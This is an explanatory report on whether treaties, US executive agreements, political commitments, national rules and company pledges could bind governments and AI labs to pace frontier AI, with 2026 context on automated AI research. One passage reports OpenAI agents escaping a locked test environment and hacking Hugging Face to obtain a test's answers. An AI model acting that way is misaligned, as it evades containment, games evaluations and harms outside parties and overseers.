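# Executive agreements, reciprocal national rules and laboratory commitments as alternatives to a binding AI treaty

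## What makes a promise about AI binding, and on whom

An international AI treaty would commit governments to limit how far or how fast companies develop advanced AI. Treaties are slow to make. In the United States, for example, two-thirds of the senators present must approve one. In 2026 the leading AI companies reported that AI was doing a growing share of the work of building AI, and attention turned to measures that governments could adopt sooner. A US president can conclude an executive agreement without the two-thirds vote. Leaders can make a political commitment, which neither side intends to be legally binding. Countries can adopt matching national rules, and AI companies can make their own pledges. Most proposals concern frontier models, which are the AI models at or near the highest capability at the time. The United States and China matter most because they host the leading developers.

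The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty. A hypothetical executive agreement on AI is a US–Chinese text that would take effect on signature and halt training runs above a certain size for six months. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries including the United States and China recognised that frontier AI could cause serious harm, is a political commitment. US export controls are national rules, and in 2026 they led Anthropic, a leading AI company, to suspend two of its models for several weeks. OpenAI has made a company pledge to pause development at the "critical" tier of its safety policy until it can build better controls, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Companies also make joint pledges to a government,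 as in the White House Accord of September 2026.

People call several of these promises "binding" but mean different things by it. They may mean that a state owes a legal duty to other states, that someone can hold the government to the promise in its own courts, or that the company training the models has to obey. The same document can be binding in one of these senses and not in another.

### Is the state bound towards other states?

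International law determines which promises about AI are binding and on whom. Its main text on this is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 2 defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed ...". A treaty may span several documents and have any name. A promise by OpenAI to the White House does not qualify because a company is not a state. A spoken promise between two presidents does not qualify either, although Article 3 allows that unwritten agreements may have legal force under other rules.

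A treaty differs from a political commitment in being "governed by international law", and whether an agreement is so governed depends on what the parties intended. An agreement's title is weak evidence of that intent. US State Department regulations presume that an agreement is legally binding unless it contains a clause to the contrary, as Mulligan explains in *International Law and Agreements* (2023), written for Congress's research service. Overturning the presumption takes clear evidence. Two leaders who want an AI statement to remain political would therefore be safer saying so in the text.

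Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties says that a treaty in force binds its parties and that they must perform it in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". Under Article 27, a state cannot justify a failure to perform by pointing to its own law. If the United States made a treaty with China to cap the size of training runs and Congress then refused to enact the cap, the United States would still be in breach. Article 46 allows a narrow exception for consent that manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties.

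The United States never joined this convention. It signed in April 1970, but the Senate has not consented, according to a State Department statement in the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014). US courts and the executive branch still generally treat the convention as a good guide to customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states even without a treaty, though Mulligan cites a witness at a 2016 Senate hearing who testified that the Senate sees important differences between the convention and custom.

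The word "treaty" can also confuse because it has a narrower meaning in American usage. Under the US Constitution, it means an agreement approved by two-thirds of the senators present, which lawyers call an Article II treaty. Most of the binding agreements the United States makes are instead executive agreements, which rest on an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own powers.

An executive agreement has the same status in international law as a treaty made under Article II of the US Constitution. It is a written agreement between states under international law, so it meets the definition of a treaty in Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The same article leaves each country free to use the word "treaty" differently in its own law. Signature alone can express a state's consent to be bound, if the parties so agree. Curtis Bradley, William Dodge and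 Oona Hathaway, who are drafting the American Law Institute's restatement of this area of law, also write in The ALI Adviser that the two kinds of agreement have equal status internationally.

The Philippine constitution allows foreign troops only under a treaty that the other country also recognises as a treaty. The United States had handled its Visiting Forces Agreement with the Philippines as an executive agreement, but the Philippine Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that this made no difference. According to the case digest *Bayan vs Zamora October 10, 2000* (2008), the court reasoned that an executive agreement is as binding as a treaty under international law.

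### Is the government bound at home?

A promise that binds the United States abroad may have no force in US courts. Judges enforce a provision of an international agreement directly only if it is "self-executing", meaning that it takes effect as domestic law without further legislation. Otherwise, Congress must first pass a statute. Until it does, Mulligan writes, existing US law still applies, and the country may be breaking its commitment to its partners.

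An AI agreement with enforcement provisions would probably need legislation from Congress. Lower courts have stated that an agreement cannot by itself authorize federal spending, and others have suggested that it cannot create crimes. On that view, Congress would have to act before a US–Chinese deal could fund inspectors or expose executives to prison for a secret training run, even if the president had signed it.

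Congress can also pass a later law that overrides a treaty or a congressionally approved executive agreement, and US courts will then apply the later law. But as ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* points out, the override leaves the United States in breach of its obligation to its partner. Judges dislike that result, so they try to read the law and the agreement as consistent.

A purely national rule has full force at home but creates no duty to anyone abroad. If the United States and China each capped training runs by statute, either could repeal its cap the next day without breaking a promise to the other, unless they had also made an agreement.

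### Is the company bound?

The parties to a treaty are states. An agreement between the United States and China will usually bind Anthropic or DeepSeek only when each government turns it into domestic law or applies it through existing powers.

National powers such as export controls can bind an AI company without an international agreement. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline to comply with export controls, and later restored access. Nolan reports that OpenAI had to postpone the general launch of GPT-5.6 and limit access by tier after officials judged its capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models.

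That July, by contrast, OpenAI paused some of its training voluntarily. Its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI lost training time, but it chose when the pause began, what it covered and when it ended. Outsiders can enforce a company's pledge only if something else, such as a contract or a statute, allows them to.

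| Instrument | Is the state bound towards other states? | Is the government bound at home? | Is the company bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Yes | Where self-executing, or once Congress legislates | Usually only through domestic law |
| Executive agreement | Yes | As above, and depending on the legal authority behind it | Usually only through domestic law |
| Political commitment | No | No | No |
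| National rule | No | Yes, until the state changes it | Yes, if the rule covers it |
| Laboratory commitment | No | No | Only if a contract or law makes the promise enforceable |

### Why speed became the issue in 2026

The search for faster instruments is driven by worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how far the company's own work has moved in that direction. It states that the process is not complete and may never be. Still, as of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. On a recurring test in which the model must make a small AI training program run faster, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May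 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

Choosing what to work on is harder to automate, and the evidence on it is more limited. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. The best model beat the human's choice 64% of the time, but Anthropic had picked these moments because the human had done badly. On 127 others, where the human's move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

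OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says that people still set the priorities and that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there is a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

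People still disagreed that summer about whether all this was already making the models improve faster. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, noted that Anthropic's benchmarks put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August.

Even the older trend in AI progress makes treaty negotiation difficult. One common measure of progress is the length of software task a model can finish, based on how long the task takes a human. IFP estimates that this length doubles roughly every seven months, while Anthropic estimates about every four. Over a year of negotiation, tasks would become about three times as long at the first rate and eight times as long at the second. By the time diplomats signed an agreement, it would apply to a newer generation of models than the one they began discussing. Anthropic raises a similar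 concern about checking compliance, since inspection regimes for nuclear arms control took decades to build and it doubts there will be that much time for AI.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later over 1,300. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

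Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the full letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society may need more time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, because the others would pull ahead. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players might be safer if all held back, yet each has a reason not to. So the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

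The letter's signatories asked for a way to slow or stop AI development, but explicitly did not ask anyone to use it yet. The letter bound nobody. An employee's signature does not commit the employer, and on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg was attacking rival labs for what he called their talk of doom.

The central word, "pacing", was left undefined. It ordinarily means deliberately slowing frontier development at chosen points without stopping it altogether, which leaves a great deal open. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in the week after the letter, defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction, and offers four ways to do this. The bluntest is a temporary pause, during which companies could use their computing power only to serve customers. A softer version would reserve perhaps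 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company must publish. Another would allow companies to use a model in their AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious would cap risk, which outside assessors would measure.

IFP calls the term "pacing" vague and proposes something much milder. The government would identify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and encourage companies that cross a threshold to move resources into safety work or into applying existing AI. Capabilities could then still improve much faster than they did in 2026. Someone who signed up for "pacing" could therefore have meant either a near-halt or faster progress than the current pace.

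OpenAI's experience that August is a reason to settle the details. After it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week. Increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. A pacing rule that covers one model but doesn't address the freed-up computing power may mostly shift work to other models.

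Apart from a general request for "technical" tools, the letter also lacks any means of verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping its promise. Anthropic distinguishes verification from detection, a lower standard, and thinks even detection is harder for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and their inputs have many innocent uses. A party that cheats while the others wait could take the lead. Anthropic also thinks a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and the letter covers none of these.

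Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers think of today's security lapses when signers meant the loss of human control. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. The signers' own comments show that their views differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted a coordinated slowdown, while Gao's colleague Dean Ball did not know whether one would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan.

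The letter does not mention a legal form either, so it leaves open who would be bound. Ball thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wanted to start with stronger transparency rules at home. In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on the companies themselves to pace development together, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Although their own laws are binding, they asked for a voluntary promise. Even a voluntary promise may be subject to antitrust law if competitors agree to slow down together, as Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out when signing the July letter.

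## The binding treaty: how it is made and what it secures

An AI treaty between the United States and China would go through several steps before any company had to change what it was doing. Diplomats negotiate a text and governments sign it. In the United States, the president then sends it to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee usually holds hearings before the full chamber votes on whether to consent to ratification, sometimes with conditions. If the Senate consents, the president can ratify the treaty or decline to. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify. The treaty enters into force once it has the ratifications its text requires. Countries may still have to pass laws to carry it out, and the parties have to recruit inspectors if the treaty provides for any.

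### How long the steps take

The usual model for an AI treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution on AI that calls for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, as The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

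The United States put forward a first draft of the NPT in August 1965, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. The Senate consented the following March. The treaty also needed ratification by Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states, so it did not enter into force until March 1970. Inspections took longer still, even though the inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), had existed since 1957. Members without nuclear weapons had 180 days to start negotiating separate inspection agreements with the IAEA, and then up to 18 months to bring them into force.

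| Treaty | Negotiation | Signature to entry into force | US Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Under two weeks, after five years of unsuccessful talks | Two months | 80–19 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three years | 20 months | 83–15 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 12 years | Four years and three months | 74–26 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Two and a half years | Not in force | 48–51, rejected |
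| New START (2010) | One year | Ten months | 71–26 |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Two years | Not in force | None |

The NPT took about four and a half years from first draft to entry into force. In March 2025, the evaluation group METR estimated that the length of software task an AI model can finish was doubling every seven months. If that pace continued, it would double about eight times in four and a half years.

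Treaties can be much faster than this. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks, and it was in force by October. They finished quickly because they left out underground tests, after years of deadlock over how to inspect for them. Each side could detect the remaining kinds of test with its own instruments. An AI treaty could hardly use the same shortcut, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or serving customers. New START, a US–Russian treaty limiting nuclear warheads and launchers, was also fairly quick, but its negotiators could reuse inspection practices from a 1991 treaty.

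### What can apply before ratification

Signing a treaty has some legal effect of its own. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty already applies to the states that have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio points out in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

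The duty is narrow, because a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose but does not yet have to comply with its terms. Suppose the United States and China signed a cap on the size of training runs. Ordinary training above the cap would probably remain lawful until the treaty took effect. Rushing through one enormous run to produce the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent might breach Article 18, but the run could be over long before lawyers settled the question. A state can also end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. The United States did so in May 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in December 2000.

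Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows a stronger commitment called provisional application, in which states agree to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. The chosen provisions then bind them, although a state can normally stop by telling the others that it will not become a party. In September 2013 Syria promised to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally for the month before its membership took effect, and international inspectors reached Damascus within that month. Provisional application can also last for decades. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

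The United States and China could agree to apply an AI treaty's training cap from signature, while the rest of the treaty awaits ratification. But before the Senate votes, a US president needs some other legal authority to make that promise. In American law, such a promise is close to an executive agreement.

### Why a ratified treaty may not reach the companies

Ratification would place the United States under a legal obligation to China, but it might not impose any new rule on OpenAI or Anthropic. The Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows why. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. The authorities had not told him that he could contact the Mexican consulate, a right the United States had guaranteed by treaty. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of Medellín and 50 other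 Mexicans, and President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply.

In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Texas did not have to carry out the review of José Medellín's conviction that the International Court of Justice had ordered. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions in cases to which it is a party. The majority read this as a promise that the political branches of government would act, not as an instruction to judges. It also held that the president could not turn such a promise into domestic law on his own. The United States still owed Mexico the review under international law, but Texas executed Medellín that August.

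Courts would probably treat a clause in which each government agrees not to permit training above a certain size the same way, because it too is a promise about what governments will do. Unless a statute already gave the president the power, Congress would have to pass one before anyone could enforce the cap against a company. Congress passed such a statute for the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1998, 18 months after the treaty entered into force and more than five years after the United States signed it. Congress could save time by preparing an AI statute while the Senate was considering the treaty. The statute would also need a majority in the House of Representatives.

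### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The only AI treaty that states have concluded has little to do with frontier models. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the convention on May 17, 2024. It covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Its parties must keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, make remedies available for human rights violations, and have a framework for managing risks.

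These obligations apply in full to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For other companies, a state can apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. Norway has chosen to apply the obligations, while Ukraine has chosen to take other measures, according to their declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The European Union has said it will apply the obligations through its AI Act.

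The convention contains no duties specific to frontier models because it is technology-neutral. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues explain in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) that it concentrates on AI's effects on democracy and the rule of law rather than on technical details. It sets no limit on training and requires no test of dangerous capabilities, so the same principles cover a frontier model and a program that screens benefit claims. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), Hoxtell expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effectiveness.

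Governments could add stricter duties in their national laws, but few have. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

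The convention is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed, according to LexBlog. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States but not China, and one ratification. The European Union ratified it on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU is not a Council of Europe member, so three member ratifications were still needed. Even if the missing ratifications had arrived in December 2026, the convention would not have entered into force until April 2027.

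Portfolio describes an explanation from the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments get credit for supporting a binding AI treaty when they sign it. When they ratify it, they have to change domestic rules, and once it entered into force, a conference of the parties would monitor what they do. A government that mainly wanted the credit has little reason to ratify quickly. This problem would be worse for a treaty that limited frontier AI, because complying would require governments to give up much more.

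### A draft treaty to halt frontier development

The fullest draft of such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI capabilities from advancing until development can safely continue, which they think could take decades. People could keep using existing models.

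The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) a training run uses. According to MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, a run above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and any run above 10²⁴ would be illegal. A lower ceiling of 10²³ applies to post-training, the training a model receives after its initial training. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the 10²⁴ limit. GPT-4, from 2023, took more than ten times that limit.

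To enforce the limits, the coalition would track chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. MIRI compares a cluster of 16 to one that a well-funded university laboratory might own. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers build more capable models within the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after two years a training run at the legal maximum would achieve what had previously taken nine times as much computation, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 used.

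An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and decide unanimously. Beneath it, a technical body would track chips, monitor training and update the thresholds, subject to a veto by either country. The head of this body, the Director-General, could make emergency changes to key thresholds without prior approval, but these would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them. If a new training method made small runs dangerous, the Director-General could lower the limit within days, without an amendment or new ratification.

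Unanimity makes the draft easier for two rival powers to accept, but also lets either obstruct it. The Council approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. As MIRI describes the rule, the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own data centre. The draft partly compensates by providing for each country to monitor the other with its own intelligence services. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military force.

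Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would have drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would take losses. Governments could also abuse the powers to monitor computing and track researchers. They answer this last concern by arguing that superintelligence controlled by a company's few leaders would be a worse concentration of power. They think restricting research is normally a bad idea but necessary here.

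Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends largely on how great the danger is and how long it would take to make AI safe. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or that a short pause would be enough, has much less reason to accept it. One argument for a short pause is that AI could soon do the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable or trustworthy enough.

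The draft may also be going out of date. Its authors believed in November 2025 that it would work technically if governments adopted it immediately. They also wanted the halt to come before anyone trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as the training of new ones, which is more invasive. By the summer of 2026, AI was already doing a large share of the research work at Anthropic and OpenAI. A treaty that took as long as the NPT would probably arrive too late for the original design.

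### What a treaty adds

A treaty that two-thirds of the Senate supports has backing in both parties, unless one of them is exceptionally dominant. That backing makes it more likely that Congress will pass the necessary statute and pay for inspectors, and that the next president will keep to the deal. Faster instruments would struggle to match these advantages. The other side in the negotiation knows that a president can sign an executive agreement without such support.

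Long negotiations also have some value when the subject is inspection, because governments have to settle which buildings inspectors may enter, how much notice they must give and how much of a company's code they may see. Two leaders can promise "verification" in a joint statement without settling any of these questions.

The last advantage is a permanent organisation with the authority to adjust AI limits, which need frequent changes. In principle governments could create such a body by executive agreement, and even a political commitment can include strict inspections. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did, although the United States regarded it as non-binding. But the inspectors came from the IAEA, which already had decades of experience and a treaty behind it, and AI has no equivalent agency.

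### Could an AI treaty pass the Senate?

A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate if all 100 senators vote. The best recent evidence of support for an AI agreement is a letter that 17 senators sent to President Trump on September 23, 2026, the day before his summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes the letter as a call for a formal agreement on the development, testing and use of frontier models. The senators wanted the talks to cover monitoring models and technical means of verifying any agreement. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

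All 17 were Democrats, and they made up only about a third of the 47 senators then in the Democratic caucus and a quarter of the votes a treaty would need. A senator who wants talks may still dislike the treaty that results, and "formal agreement" could equally mean an executive agreement. But senators who did not sign may be open to the idea. James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, told Semafor in May that the United States and China needed a dialogue so that there would be "some kind of international agreement".

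Many senators care more about staying ahead of China, and a treaty along MIRI's lines would deliberately give up US dominance in AI. After the summit, Steve Daines, a Republican, praised the two presidents for working together but stressed that the United States must continue to lead in AI, as IANS reported in *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*. Some Democrats agree. The office of Senator Coons, a Delaware Democrat, publicised a Senate resolution that calls US dominance in AI vital to national security and applauds efforts to deny China advanced chips (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

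The elections of November 2026 cut the number of Republican votes a treaty would need in the Senate from 20 to 11, assuming all Democrats and the independents who sit with them vote for it. From January 2027 the Senate will have 54 Democrats and two such independents. New START won the votes of 13 Republicans in 2010, but it limited weapons that both countries had been reducing for decades, and it did not require a booming American industry to stop growing.

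The president is a bigger obstacle, because the Senate cannot negotiate a treaty or vote on one that the president has not submitted. The day before the senators wrote, Trump told the United Nations that the United States was far ahead of China and that he would not stifle AI's growth, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr, which relayed a Politico story. He also rejected a global body to govern AI. A treaty with MIRI's limits is therefore out of reach for now, and Senate votes for a milder one would matter only if Trump wanted it.

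A serious accident could change this quickly. The US Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty with 80 votes less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and MIRI expects a comparable scare might create the political will for the agreement it proposes. Even then, the two countries would have to work out how to inspect each other's data centres.

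## Executive agreements: binding other states without the Senate's two-thirds

A US president can bind the country to an AI agreement with China without 67 votes in the Senate. From 1939 to 1989, the United States concluded 702 Article II treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, according to State Department figures in The ALI Adviser, so executive agreements made up about 94% of the total. In the first 50 years under the Constitution, treaties were more common, with 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements.

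Presidents have less freedom than these figures suggest, because Congress was involved in most of the agreements. A study of agreements from 1946 to 1972 found that 88.3% rested at least partly on a statute, 6.2% on an earlier treaty and 5.5% solely on the president's authority.

### Where the authority comes from

Congress can authorise an agreement in advance. Officials then negotiate and sign it within the terms of the statute, without another vote in Congress. Congress did this as early as 1790, when it empowered the president to borrow from foreign countries to pay off the Revolutionary War debt. Two years later it allowed the Postmaster General to arrange mail delivery with foreign postmasters. The State Department relies on statutes more than on any other authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). Some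 of these statutes do not mention agreements. To support a deal with Canada on flood control in the Columbia River basin, the department cited an existing treaty and a law that funded the deal. Congress has passed no law that plainly authorises a US–Chinese limit on AI training, but an administration that wanted a quick agreement might interpret an existing law broadly.

Congress can also approve an agreement after the president has signed it. The president sends the text to both houses, which pass a bill or joint resolution by ordinary majorities. The president then signs the legislation and notifies the other country that the United States accepts the agreement. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993. Although a bill needs only a majority to pass, the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on it. If every Democrat and allied independent in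 the Senate of January 2027 voted for an AI agreement, it would need four Republican votes by this route, compared with 11 for a treaty. It would also have to pass the House.

Some scholars, including Laurence Tribe of Harvard in 1995, have argued that the Constitution allows important international agreements to be made only through the Treaty Clause. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) rejects this view, citing two centuries of practice and Supreme Court decisions, and concludes that Congress can authorise even arms control by executive agreement. The office advises the executive branch, which benefits from this conclusion, but most scholars also accept agreements authorised by Congress.

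An earlier treaty can also authorize an executive agreement. The Supreme Court upheld an agreement with Japan on who could try American soldiers for crimes, partly because the Senate had approved the underlying security treaty knowing that the agreement would follow. The United States has no treaty in force that could authorize an executive agreement limiting AI training.

The remaining basis for an agreement is the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution. It is the fastest, because the agreement can take effect the day the president or an authorised official signs it, but it is also the least certain.

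### How far a president can go alone

Article II makes the president commander in chief, but it does not expressly grant the power to conduct foreign relations or make executive agreements. Presidents infer both powers from it. The Congressional Research Service lists recent agreements for which the State Department cited only Article II as authority, including a security agreement with Ukraine and the agreement that established the Board of Peace. The department did not explain how the article supported them. Courts have said little about the limits of this authority.

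The Supreme Court strongly supported the president's power to make executive agreements in *United States v. Belmont* (1937). When President Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet government in 1933, Moscow transferred to the United States its claims to the American assets of Russian companies it had nationalised. One of these companies had deposited money with August Belmont, a New York banker, whose executors refused to hand it over. The Court held that the president could make the agreement without the Senate and that it prevailed over New York's policy. An AI agreement might similarly displace a conflicting state law. *Belmont* does not establish that a president can set aside an act of Congress or create a new restriction on private business.

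*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the main obstacle to a president using an executive agreement alone to restrict AI companies. President Truman had seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so. Lawyers also apply Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion to international agreements, although the case did not concern one. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, weakest when the action goes against Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. A president who ordered OpenAI to stop training because of a deal with China, with no statute behind the order, would have uncertain authority at best.

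*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) shows how an executive agreement can affect companies' legal claims when Congress has accepted similar agreements. In January 1981 the United States agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send many of the claims to an international tribunal. In return, Iran released 52 American hostages. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, said Iran owed it over $3 million for work on a planned nuclear plant, and sued to stop the government from suspending its case. The Court ruled against the company. It held that an emergency powers statute allowed the president to cancel court orders that had frozen Iranian assets. No statute expressly allowed him to suspend the lawsuits, but the Court upheld the suspension because Congress had long accepted similar settlements of claims against foreign governments. The justices stressed that their decision was narrow.

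Congress has no comparable record of accepting agreements that stop companies from developing a product. In Medellín, the 2008 death penalty case, the Court again treated the settlement of claims as a special area and refused to extend the president's power beyond it. A president acting alone could probably promise China what the executive branch can do itself, such as sharing information about AI accidents or keeping government laboratories from training certain models. A promise to halt commercial training would be legally safe only if a statute already gave the president power over the companies.

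China might also worry that a later administration would call the agreement void because the Senate never approved it. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, this argument works only if the violation of domestic law was "manifest". The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) explains that it usually would not be, because Americans themselves disagree about when the Senate must consent, and a foreign government can hardly be expected to know. There may be an exception for agreements as momentous as the United Nations Charter or the North Atlantic Treaty. A long halt to frontier AI might be momentous enough for the argument to arise, but a limit lasting a few months is much less likely to be.

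### What Congress has to be told

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because presidents were making commitments without involving or even informing it. The original law required the State Department to send Congress the text of an agreement within 60 days after it entered into force. Congress tightened the law in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must now report every month on the agreements it signed or finalised during the previous month, including those not yet in force. It must also describe the legal authority for each one in detail and explain any reliance on Article II.

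The department must publish most texts within 120 days of their entry into force. Agreements containing classified information are exempt, which could matter for an AI deal that details inspections or intelligence monitoring. Congress would still have to receive the text. This reporting duty also covers oral agreements, whose substance the department must put in writing, and, since 2023, some non-binding instruments.

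The law helps Congress object to an agreement but doesn't give it a vote. An AI agreement could take effect on signature, several weeks before the monthly report reached Congress. Congress could then refuse to fund the agreement or pass a bill restricting it, but the president could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress would have more influence over an agreement that needed its funding or new enforcement powers from the start.

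### Would a cap on AI training limit US armaments?

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 contains a more direct restriction, now at 22 U.S.C. 2573(b) and reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Policy formulation*. It forbids any action under an act of Congress that would commit the United States to reducing or limiting its armed forces or "armaments" in a militarily significant way, unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress passes further legislation. The requirement of military significance was added in 1994. Before that, even a minor limit could fall under the rule.

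Whether the provision covers a cap on AI training depends on what counts as an armament of the United States. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 35* defines arms control broadly, to include "armaments of all kinds", but this does not settle whether an AI model is an armament. A general-purpose model that OpenAI trains to sell to offices and programmers is not obviously one, and it does not belong to the United States. A cap on only commercial training would probably fall outside the provision.

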